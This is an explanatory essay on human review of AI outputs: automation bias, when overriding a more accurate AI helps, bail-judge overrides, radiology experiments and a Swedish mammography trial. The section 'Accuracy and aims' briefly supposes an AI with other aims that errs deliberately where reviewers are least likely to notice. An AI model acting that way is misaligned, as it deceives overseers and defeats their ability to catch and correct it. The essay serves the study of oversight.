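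On average, the teachers rated the AI's grading ability below the colleague's, whether the grade was harsh or generous. The gap was smaller when the grade was harsh, and Goulas and colleagues suggest that people take harshness as a sign of competence. In their statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for much of the label's effect. But the teachers gave these ratings after choosing their grades, and the researchers call this part of the evidence suggestive. The safest conclusion is that an AI label can make professionals correct an obvious error less, even if they don't think the AI is better than a human.

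*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers had significantly less influence, even though the researchers paid them to persuade. The chatbot may simply have argued better, so the result doesn't show that people respected it more.

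The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants read that a bank had provided it and that the bank had an interest in their choice. This should worry anyone who relies on overseers to distinguish an AI's skill from its aims, because these participants had a clear reason to doubt the motives behind the advice.

### Overrating oneself

Whether people believe an AI is better than they are depends on their opinion of themselves as well as their opinion of the AI. He and colleagues gave 249 people logic questions with AI advice and found that those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. A tutorial that showed people the right answers and explained their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate. Among people who had overrated themselves, reliance on the AI then improved somewhat, though not by a statistically significant amount. Among those who had underrated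 themselves, it got worse. He and colleagues suggest that once these people learned how well they had done, they may have come to think themselves better than the AI. So underrating one's own judgement can be useful when the AI's advice is good.

The same person can undervalue an AI's advice and still check it less. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident about their own information, but also put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high. An overseer might therefore hold too firmly to her own view when she disagrees with the AI, and still look less closely when its confidence is high.

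### Workload, time pressure, blame and convenience

People may also stop checking for reasons unrelated to how good they think the AI is. The officials who processed Robodebt notices had volume targets to meet. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, an article on pilots who supervise armed drones, says that excessive trust in AI sometimes comes from laziness and complacency and sometimes from circumstances. If a drone lists several targets during a battle, the pilot may not have time to examine each one and may overlook a civilian aircraft among them.

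In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people 30 seconds for each puzzle. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72% of the time with the deadline and 75% without it, so the deadline did not make them more likely to follow it. But it did make them worse at solving the puzzles themselves. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong rejected its answer and found the right one about 20% of the time. Under time pressure, this fell to 6%. A rushed overseer may therefore notice an error and still be unable to correct it.

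Belief and convenience are hard to separate because whether people check the AI depends on both. In Dell'Acqua's model, a heavier workload or a tighter deadline would raise *C*, the cost of effort. If *C* rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the recruiter stops studying the candidate she is 80% sure about after using the less precise AI, even though her opinion of the AI hasn't changed. If checking took no effort, she would have no reason to stop, however good she thought the AI was.

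Fear of blame could make people defer even when they trust their own judgement more. A doctor who wrongly overrules DocBot has to defend that decision, whereas one who follows its wrong advice can say she followed the system. None of these experiments exposed people to a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing, so they provide little evidence of how strong this motive is. There is a hint of something similar among the Greek teachers, as those who saw the AI as responsible for its grade tended to correct less of the error when it graded too harshly. Here too, though, they rated its responsibility after grading.

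If convenience is the problem, paying people to be accurate should help. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20%. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just more suspicious.

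The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible. The money gave people a reason to make an effort, while the feedback let them discover that the chatbot was often wrong, which probably lowered their opinion of it. Money helped only a little in the film experiment, where the share of people willing to admit they didn't know rose from 3% to 8%, according to The Next Web.

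Reward and feedback also did not make wrong advice less harmful. They made people much better at solving puzzles alone, but wrong advice from the chatbot still lowered accuracy from 64% to 46%, compared with a drop from 42% to 31% without reward and feedback. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because each person tried only one puzzle alone, but there is no sign that the drop got smaller.

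An organisation that wants its reviewers to check more would need to know which of these causes applies. Giving them fewer cases helps if they are overloaded, and protecting those who overrule the system helps if they fear blame. If they overestimate a poor AI, telling them its real accuracy may be enough, as it was in the lie-detection experiment. But this won't work if the AI is better than they are, because the true figure will give them more reason to stop checking.

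## When is it right to defer, and what can a weaker judge still add?

Whether reviewers should stop checking an accurate AI depends on what their checks achieve. A reviewer can correct the AI's errors, but she can also reject correct answers. As the AI improves, it makes fewer errors for her to catch, and she has more chances to reject a correct answer by mistake.

### How good an override has to be

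Take a yes/no question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. The AI is right with probability *a*. A reviewer looks at every answer and overrides a share *d* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always corrects it, and overriding a right one always spoils it. So review improves accuracy only if:

(1 − a)·d > a·f, which is the same as d/f > a/(1 − a)

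The ratio d/f shows how well she tells wrong answers from right ones. It has to exceed the odds that the AI is right.

Suppose she overrides half of the wrong answers and only 2% of the right ones.

| Over 1,000 cases | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the AI | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong answers she corrects | 25 | 5 |
| Right answers she spoils | 19 | about 20 |
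| Net effect of her review | 6 more correct | about 15 fewer correct |

The careful reviewer is 25 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. That ratio is high enough to improve accuracy with the 95% AI, where it must exceed 19, but not with the 99% AI, where it must exceed 99. She breaks even when the AI is right about 96% of the time. A reviewer who always agrees has a *d* and an *f* of zero, so she adds nothing to accuracy, but with the 99% AI she still does better than the careful reviewer.

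Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for problems among many normal cases. In those terms, *d* is the reviewer's hit rate and *f* is her false-alarm rate. When errors are rare, the harm from even a low false-alarm rate can outweigh the benefit of a high hit rate.

Bayes' rule, which is used to calculate how far evidence should shift the odds, gives the same threshold. Before the reviewer looks at a case, the odds that the AI is right are 19 to 1, because it is right 95% of the time. Suppose she then reads the scan without seeing the AI's answer, and her readings are right 80% of the time. She is four times as likely to disagree with the AI when it is wrong as when it is right, so her disagreement cuts the odds to 4.75 to 1. The AI is therefore still right in 83% of their disagreements. To justify overruling it on her reading alone, her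 disagreement would have to cut the odds by a factor of more than 19, which means she would have to be right more than 95% of the time herself.

Weaker judges can still be useful. If three independent readers, each right 80% of the time, all disagree with an AI that is right 95% of the time, their combined evidence has a strength of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, against the AI's 19, so they should overrule it. A single reader may also be much more reliable on some cases than on others. Suppose she is sure of her answer in one case in five, and is right in 98% of those cases. Her evidence then has a strength of 49. If she overrides the AI only when she is sure, she corrects about 10 errors in 1,000 cases and overturns about 4 right answers, even though she is right only 80% of the time overall.

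Real reviewers seem much worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. The paper's averages imply that people ended up rejecting about 45% of its wrong answers and 18% of its right ones. They were therefore 2.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but needed to be about 3.3 times as likely just to match the accuracy of accepting everything. Their main problem was stubbornness, since they switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right.

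Overriding an AI is even harder when a question has more than two possible answers, because a reviewer can notice an error without knowing the right answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two best answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the right answer only 29% of the time.

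### Costs, and facts the AI doesn't have

The formula counts all errors equally, but a missed cancer usually does more harm than a needless follow-up test. Suppose an AI declares 1,000 patients free of cancer and is right for 99% of them. The reviewer from the table would find five of the ten missed cancers and send about 20 healthy patients for needless tests. Accuracy would fall, but if a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless test, the review is worthwhile.

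To allow for this, we multiply the threshold by the harm from a wrong override divided by the harm from wrongly letting an answer stand. Here it drops from 99 to 9.9. If the reviewer wanted to remove a cancer warning given by an equally accurate AI, it would rise to 990. So the same doctor should need much stronger evidence to remove a warning than to add one.

A weaker judge can also help by agreeing with a stronger one when doctors need to be fairly sure before they act. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it independently, the chance is 83.1%, which might justify a risky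 treatment that a single flag could not.

The best-known argument for letting people overrule a better predictor comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 he reviewed 20 comparisons between statistical formulas and expert judgement, and found only one that he could generously count as a win for the experts. Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* retells his "broken leg" exception to trusting the formula. A model gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. Then you learn that he is in hospital with his leg in a cast, which the model can't take into account. Hardly anyone goes to the cinema in that condition, so the new fact easily outweighs the model's prediction.

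You can make this correction even if the model is better than you at predicting cinema visits, as long as you have a fact that the model lacks and that fact matters a lot. The physician whose patient refuses blood transfusions is in the same position. But according to Behavioral Scientist, people see "broken legs everywhere", meaning that they find too many exceptions.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested how often real experts make this mistake. They studied bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime if released, and the judges could override its recommendation. The researchers couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but they could estimate it because the court assigned cases to judges almost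 at random and some judges released more people than others. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't look bad simply for being lenient.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, nearly 70% of judges did no better than they would have by flipping a coin, and 90% did worse than the algorithm. The other 10% did better.

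The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar defendants, so a court couldn't have identified them by their override rates. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence about the judges' reasoning suggestive. Even so, the study gives good reason to think that Meehl's exception is real and that most of these judges could not apply it well.

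An organisation can try to ensure that its reviewers have something to add. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in child protection, where an agency deliberately limited its algorithm to information about the past, so that only the workers knew about current concerns. The workers and the algorithm complemented each other, perhaps partly because this division gave the workers an area in which they knew more. The agency also hoped it would remind them that their diligence mattered.

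### Shared errors and uneven reliability

So far, we have assumed that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the AI's. In practice, a blurry scan is hard for both. Suppose our 80% reader is right on only 40% of the cases that the 95% AI gets wrong. To stay at 80% overall, she must be right on about 82% of the cases that the AI gets right. Her disagreement then has a strength of about 2.2 instead of 4, even though her overall accuracy hasn't changed.

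Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured to what extent people and current AI models make the same mistakes. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 AI safety questions, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was dangerous, and used the most common answer among three people on each question. They chose tasks that were hard for both people and models, so the figures don't show how accurate either is in general.

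People were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78%. People's errors also correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than Sonnet's errors did with those of Google's Gemini (0.60). On these tasks, a person was a more useful second opinion than another AI of similar ability.

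But with help from an AI, people made errors more like the AI's. When people saw Sonnet's three best answers with reasons for each, their overall accuracy barely changed, but their accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The researchers did not design this as a test of cause and effect, but a second form of assistance, with Gemini, produced a similar drop. An organisation that looked only at its reviewers' overall accuracy would not notice that they had become worse at correcting the AI's mistakes, which is what it most needed them for.

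A reviewer may add more if she checks in a different way from the AI. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) counted corrected and spoiled answers as in the table above, but with AI models as the reviewers. They started from the most common of a model's 16 answers to each of 150 competition mathematics questions. When the same model reasoned through a question again, it rarely changed the answer. When it wrote eight programs to solve the question and changed the answer only if six agreed on a new one, it corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and spoiled no correct answers. Letting a weaker model overrule a stronger one tended to lower accuracy unless the rule for overriding was very strict. Similarly, a doctor who doubts DocBot's reading of a scan might do better to order a blood test than to look at the scan again.

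An AI's reliability also varies from case to case, so one of the best ways a weaker judge can help is to focus on the cases where the AI is least reliable. Suppose DocBot is now right 95% of the time overall, across 900 cases of common infections, where it is right 99% of the time, and 100 cases of rare diseases, where it is right 59% of the time. The reviewer from the table gains 6 correct decisions if she reviews every case, but about 19 if she reviews only the rare diseases, because she no longer overturns correct answers about common infections. She can do this without getting better at diagnosis, as long as she knows where DocBot is weak.

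But a rule as simple as "check the rare diseases" may be hard to find. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of using people's and models' confidence to choose between their answers. Even the best rule for each combination they tested was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always relying on the better of the two. Part of the reason is that models are sometimes confident when they are wrong. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, it expressed more confidence in the right one only about 73% of the time.

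People much weaker than an AI can still do well when they have more than one AI to choose from. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions in teams with AI systems. Alone, they got little more than a third of the questions right, while the best AI on each team got about three quarters. The teams got 81.7%. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from what both AIs had suggested, so people rarely relied on their own knowledge. They seem to have added most by recognising good answers from the AIs.

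### How people and AI perform together

That result is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of whichever was better alone by 0.23.

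When people were better than the AI, the two together beat either alone, outperforming people by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In over 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results are quite close to a test of human oversight.

In one study, an AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. The override formula fits these results. When an AI is 73% accurate, a reviewer needs evidence stronger than 2.7 to justify overriding it. If we treat both tasks as yes/no questions and the errors as independent, the strength of people's own judgement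 was 4.3 for birds and 1.2 for hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since updated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the 1,955 results also included the AI alone, and in those the combination still did worse than the better of the people or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, so the problem has persisted with more capable AI.

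Results varied widely around these averages, and researchers may not have studied the arrangements that organisations use. The 2026 analysis also relied on AI agents to read the papers, and its authors checked the agents' accuracy only on small samples. The analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Most reviewers have no such division of labour, because their job is to judge the answer the AI has just given.

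### Better AI, less effort

The override formula treats the reviewer's skill as fixed, but she may put in less effort as the AI improves. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) presents an economic model of this, in which an employer wants to find the best of several options. The AI finds it with probability *E*, at no extra cost. A worker finds the option she prefers with probability *e*, which rises with her effort. Her effort gains her little if the AI would have found a good option anyway, so she makes less effort as the AI improves.

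In a simple version, the worker and the employer want the same thing, and the worker's best choice of effort is *e* = 1 − *E*, where *E* is the AI's chance of finding the best option. The chance that the worker or the AI finds it is *e* + (1 − *e*) · *E*. Without an AI, she makes full effort and always finds the best option. With an AI that succeeds half the time, she halves her effort, and the combined chance falls to 75%. With an AI that succeeds 90% of the time, it is 91%. The employer would be better off without the AI unless it was perfect. This is an extreme case, because few workers always succeed without help, but it shows how a useful tool can make the combined result worse.

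Having the final say makes the worker try harder, but only if she would have chosen differently from the AI. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer might therefore deliberately choose a less reliable AI to keep the worker alert, or even a biased one whose suggestions she dislikes. A hospital would find it hard to justify giving its patients a worse DocBot for this reason.

The model is theoretical, though the recruiters who put in less effort with a better AI behaved much as it predicts. If the reviewer in the table also put in less effort, and caught 30% of the 95%-accurate AI's errors instead of 50%, she would correct 15 errors and spoil 19 right answers, so her review would do more harm than good.

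### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with her own reasons once she recognises a better judge. Linda Zagzebski argues that the authority's verdict should replace those reasons. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) examines what this "pre-emption" view would mean for AI and argues against it.

The main argument for pre-emption is that if an authority has a better track record than you, you will be right most often by adopting its verdicts. Mixing in your own reasons can only move your error rate back towards what it would be if you judged alone. The doctor who overrules DocBot at every disagreement does this, and so did most of the bail judges.

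Lange raises three objections, and thinks each is more serious for AI than for human experts. An authority may have missed something you know, and an AI's impressive record can lead you to assume the AI has already considered it. People can also be stuck with a bad authority, and an AI doesn't hesitate or show doubt in the ways that might warn them. Finally, someone who gives up her own reasons may get nothing in return. For example, a doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis no longer has her own grounds for believing it.

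On the "total evidence" view, which Lange defends, the AI's verdict is a weighty reason that you add to your own. You should normally defer to an AI with an established advantage, but hold back in any of four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI;
- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
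- you have independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

The last of these is Meehl's broken leg. Lange's rule is closer to pre-emption than it first appears, because under both, a reviewer should accept most of a proven AI's answers. They differ on whether she should keep looking for exceptions.

In principle, the total-evidence view must be right for someone who weighs evidence perfectly, because, as Amin and colleagues point out, she can always ignore extra information, so it can't hurt her. But real people often count the same evidence twice. If a doctor and an AI look at the same X-ray, they may agree because of the same shadow, and the doctor may wrongly treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation. In Amin and colleagues' model, if the AI and the person share most of their information, the person never gains from seeing the AI's advice. It is best to let one or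 the other decide alone, depending on how good the AI is. If AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually does best.

So the better policy depends on the reviewer. Most of the bail judges would have made fewer errors by following pre-emption, while the best 10% would have made more. A judge probably can't tell by introspection which group she belongs to, since a bad reason for overriding can feel as convincing as a good one. A court that records overrides and their outcomes has a better chance of finding out.

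Pre-emption also faces a problem when everyone adopts it, because the case for deferring rests on the AI's track record, and someone has to keep that record up to date. If every doctor replaces her own judgement with DocBot's, the hospital loses one of its ways of noticing that DocBot has got worse. A doctor can avoid this without overruling DocBot by writing down her own diagnosis and letting DocBot's stand. Her disagreements then help the hospital check the system, even if she is usually wrong.

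### Accuracy and aims

All of this assumes that the AI makes errors because the questions are hard. The formula uses only how often the AI is wrong. A system pursuing some other aim could be right 99% of the time and wrong in the few cases where an error served that aim. It might also make those errors where the reviewer was least likely to notice them, so her success in catching ordinary mistakes would be a poor guide to her chance of catching these.

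Athey and colleagues assume that their AI picks what the employer wants. Lange adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of an authority, which requires both superior knowledge and being "prepared" to help you reach your goals. DocBot's track record of correct diagnoses is evidence only of its knowledge, so overseeing a system whose aims are in doubt takes more than comparing its accuracy with a doctor's.

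## What happens when radiologists read images with AI?

Radiology adopted AI earlier than other fields of medicine, and radiologists have mostly kept the final decision. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years, but Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* reports that the number of radiologists is growing steadily. Like DocBot's doctor, a radiologist who works with AI usually sees both the image and the AI's output before she decides.

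### When the AI is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do after a breast scan. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

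| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists, who had read mammograms for almost 11 years on average, got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

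The inexperienced radiologists had read mammograms for five months on average. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, they gave the AI's accuracy a median score of 9 out of 10 and their own ratings a median score of 2. So they seem to have thought the AI was much better than they were. They were also the most likely to follow it when it suggested too high a category. But they knew less about mammograms than the others, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this belief from that of inexperience.

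We can learn little about ordinary practice from the size of these drops. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the system was wrong far more often than the AI that hospitals use, and that no patient depended on the answers. Dratsch and colleagues also didn't test anyone without suggestions. Right suggestions probably make radiologists more accurate than they would be alone, so wrong suggestions probably caused only part of the gap between the two columns.

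The table also shows the opposite error, departing from correct suggestions. The inexperienced radiologists corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions but also departed from about 20% of the right ones. At these rates, they would get about 62% of the 40 test mammograms right, compared with 70% if they accepted every suggestion. The very experienced radiologists corrected 46% of the wrong suggestions and departed from 18% of the right ones. They would get about 71% right, so by the override formula their review was only just worthwhile.

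It is also unclear whether the radiologists followed wrong suggestions because they came from an AI. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI or a human expert.

### False alarms and missed cancers

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial AI program in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine radiologists searched 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. They read each scan once with the program and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the program had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm.

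When the three least experienced readers worked alone, they were certain that these features were harmless in 19 out of 30 judgements. With the program, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 out of 30 judgements both with and without the program. Three specialists are too few to show that specialists in general resist false alarms, but their result contrasts with that of the mammogram experiment.

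The program also helped the inexperienced readers, who found all of the aneurysms with it and 69% without it. Since a missed aneurysm can be fatal, some unnecessary MRI scans may be justified.

All three groups read faster with the program, and the very experienced readers saved 23% of their time. They may have found the right places sooner or searched the rest of the scan less. Many readers assumed the program had been designed to miss very little, and they worried little about aneurysms it might have overlooked. The study couldn't test whether this made them careless, because the researchers had chosen the scans for the program's false alarms, not its misses.

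Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how well readers detect cancers that an AI misses. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The AI had failed to mark a cancer in 14 of the 60. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also fixed their gaze on slightly fewer points per second with the AI, 0.44 instead of 0.47.

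The readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, compared with 21% when they worked alone. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious in a healthy breast scan when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI, even though it had marked three areas. The AI had given those areas low suspicion scores of at most 35 out of 100. Perhaps low scores and unmarked areas reassured the readers, which would help healthy women but harm women whose cancer the AI had missed.

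It makes sense that misses would be harder to catch than false alarms. A radiologist can check a mark by looking closely at one spot, but she has to search all of an unmarked image to check it, and the AI is supposed to save her some of that work.

The evidence from ten readers is not conclusive, especially because they always read the images without AI first. AI can also shift attention in a helpful direction. In another eye-tracking study, described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), AI made radiologists better at detecting breast cancer and helped them focus more on suspicious areas.

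### When radiologists give AI too little weight

The strongest evidence that radiologists underuse AI comes from a study by Agarwal and colleagues, revised in August 2026. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray, and sometimes also saw the AI's estimated probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the radiologists' answers with the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

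The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have been more accurate if they had copied its answers. Yet seeing those answers didn't improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their average error by 4%.

When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own moved 18% closer to the AI's. Only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, but the group's answers suggest that they still trusted themselves more.

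Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist combines the two sources of information with this formula:

log(final odds) = *b* · log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* · log(her own odds)

Her own odds are her estimate before she sees the AI's output. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is if the patient has the disease than if the patient doesn't. Someone who combined them perfectly would have *b* = 1 and *d* = 1. The researchers estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight they should have.

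Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that the patient has the disease, and the AI's evidence has a strength of 16. If the two judgements are independent, she should raise her estimate to 80%. With the estimated weights, she raises it to only 38%.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's judgement too little weight and also treated it as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. The first mistake alone can't explain why the AI's help sometimes made radiologists less accurate. A radiologist who made only that mistake would adjust their judgement in the right direction, though not far enough, and would still be more accurate on average.

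In a hypothetical example, a disease shows up on 10% of X-rays. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%. The AI analyses the same shadow and puts it at 30%. Since 30% is higher than the usual 10%, she takes this as further evidence of disease and, with the estimated weights, raises her own figure to 59%. But her 50% already accounts for the shadow, so an AI estimate of only 30% for an image with a visible shadow might be a reason to lower it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI's judgement as independent of the radiologist's own would move the radiologist in the wrong direction.

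The AI helped radiologists when it was confident that a disease was absent and made their readings worse when it was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers conclude that hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and only rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's output.

Paying some radiologists extra for accuracy made no detectable difference. About 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI. Later analyses cited by Agarwal and colleagues found that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit, but radiologists who had a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

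The AI in this experiment dates from 2019, and radiologists might give more weight to a newer system with a better record. But a trial that Sánchez describes had a similar result with a chatbot. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, and their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

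### How one profession can make both errors

Radiologists can give AI too little weight on average and still follow it when it is wrong. If the AI in the formula reports a disease that isn't there, again with a strength of 16, a radiologist who had put the chance of disease at 45% raises it to 63%. Her judgment changes from probably healthy to probably ill, even though she gave the AI only a quarter of the weight its record warrants.

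Now suppose the AI is right, and another radiologist is confident that the patient is healthy, putting the chance of disease at 5%. She should raise her estimate to 46% but raises it to only 13%, so she misses the disease. Both radiologists use the same weights, but the first makes a commission error and the second neglects good advice because they differed in how sure they were at the start. This fits the experiment, where AI assistance helped uncertain radiologists and harmed those who were confident that there was no disease.

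The studies also differed in ways that would affect how much people relied on the AI. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists a finished answer, which is easy to adopt, and many of their participants were beginners. Agarwal and colleagues gave practising professionals probabilities, which they had to combine with their own view. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the chest X-ray study, told RSNA in 2025, "We're stuck between distrust and dependence."

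The same person can use an AI well on one scan and badly on the next. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output and gave reasons for any changes. They sometimes changed the BI-RADS category because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. So some residents seem to have become surer of an answer without finding anything new in the image.

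### What happened in real breast screening

The best evidence from practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial whose final results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

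In the AI group, the system gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score, and the system also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings than the standard method, which takes 2,000 readings for 1,000 women. We would expect a cut of that size if about 120 of every 1,000 women had two readers and the rest had one.

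| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They matter because finding more cancers at screening would be less impressive if just as many others were still missed. The results don't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, since the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 35% fewer and 18% more. But Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so they could conclude that AI-supported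 screening was not unacceptably worse. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers found would never have caused harm.

These are very good results for patients, but they don't show that radiologists catch the AI's mistakes, because the trial compared two whole screening programmes. Suppose there are 100 cancers and the radiologists confirm every one the AI marks. The AI might mark 78 and the radiologists find 2 of the other 22, or the AI might mark 70 and the radiologists find 10 of the other 30. Sensitivity would be 80% either way, but in the second case the radiologists would find five times as many of the cancers the AI missed.

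MASAI also reduced human attention where it would be most needed to catch cancers the AI missed. If the AI gave a low score to a woman with cancer, only one radiologist read her mammograms, and that radiologist knew the score. This is a sensible use of scarce radiologists as long as low scores are reliable.

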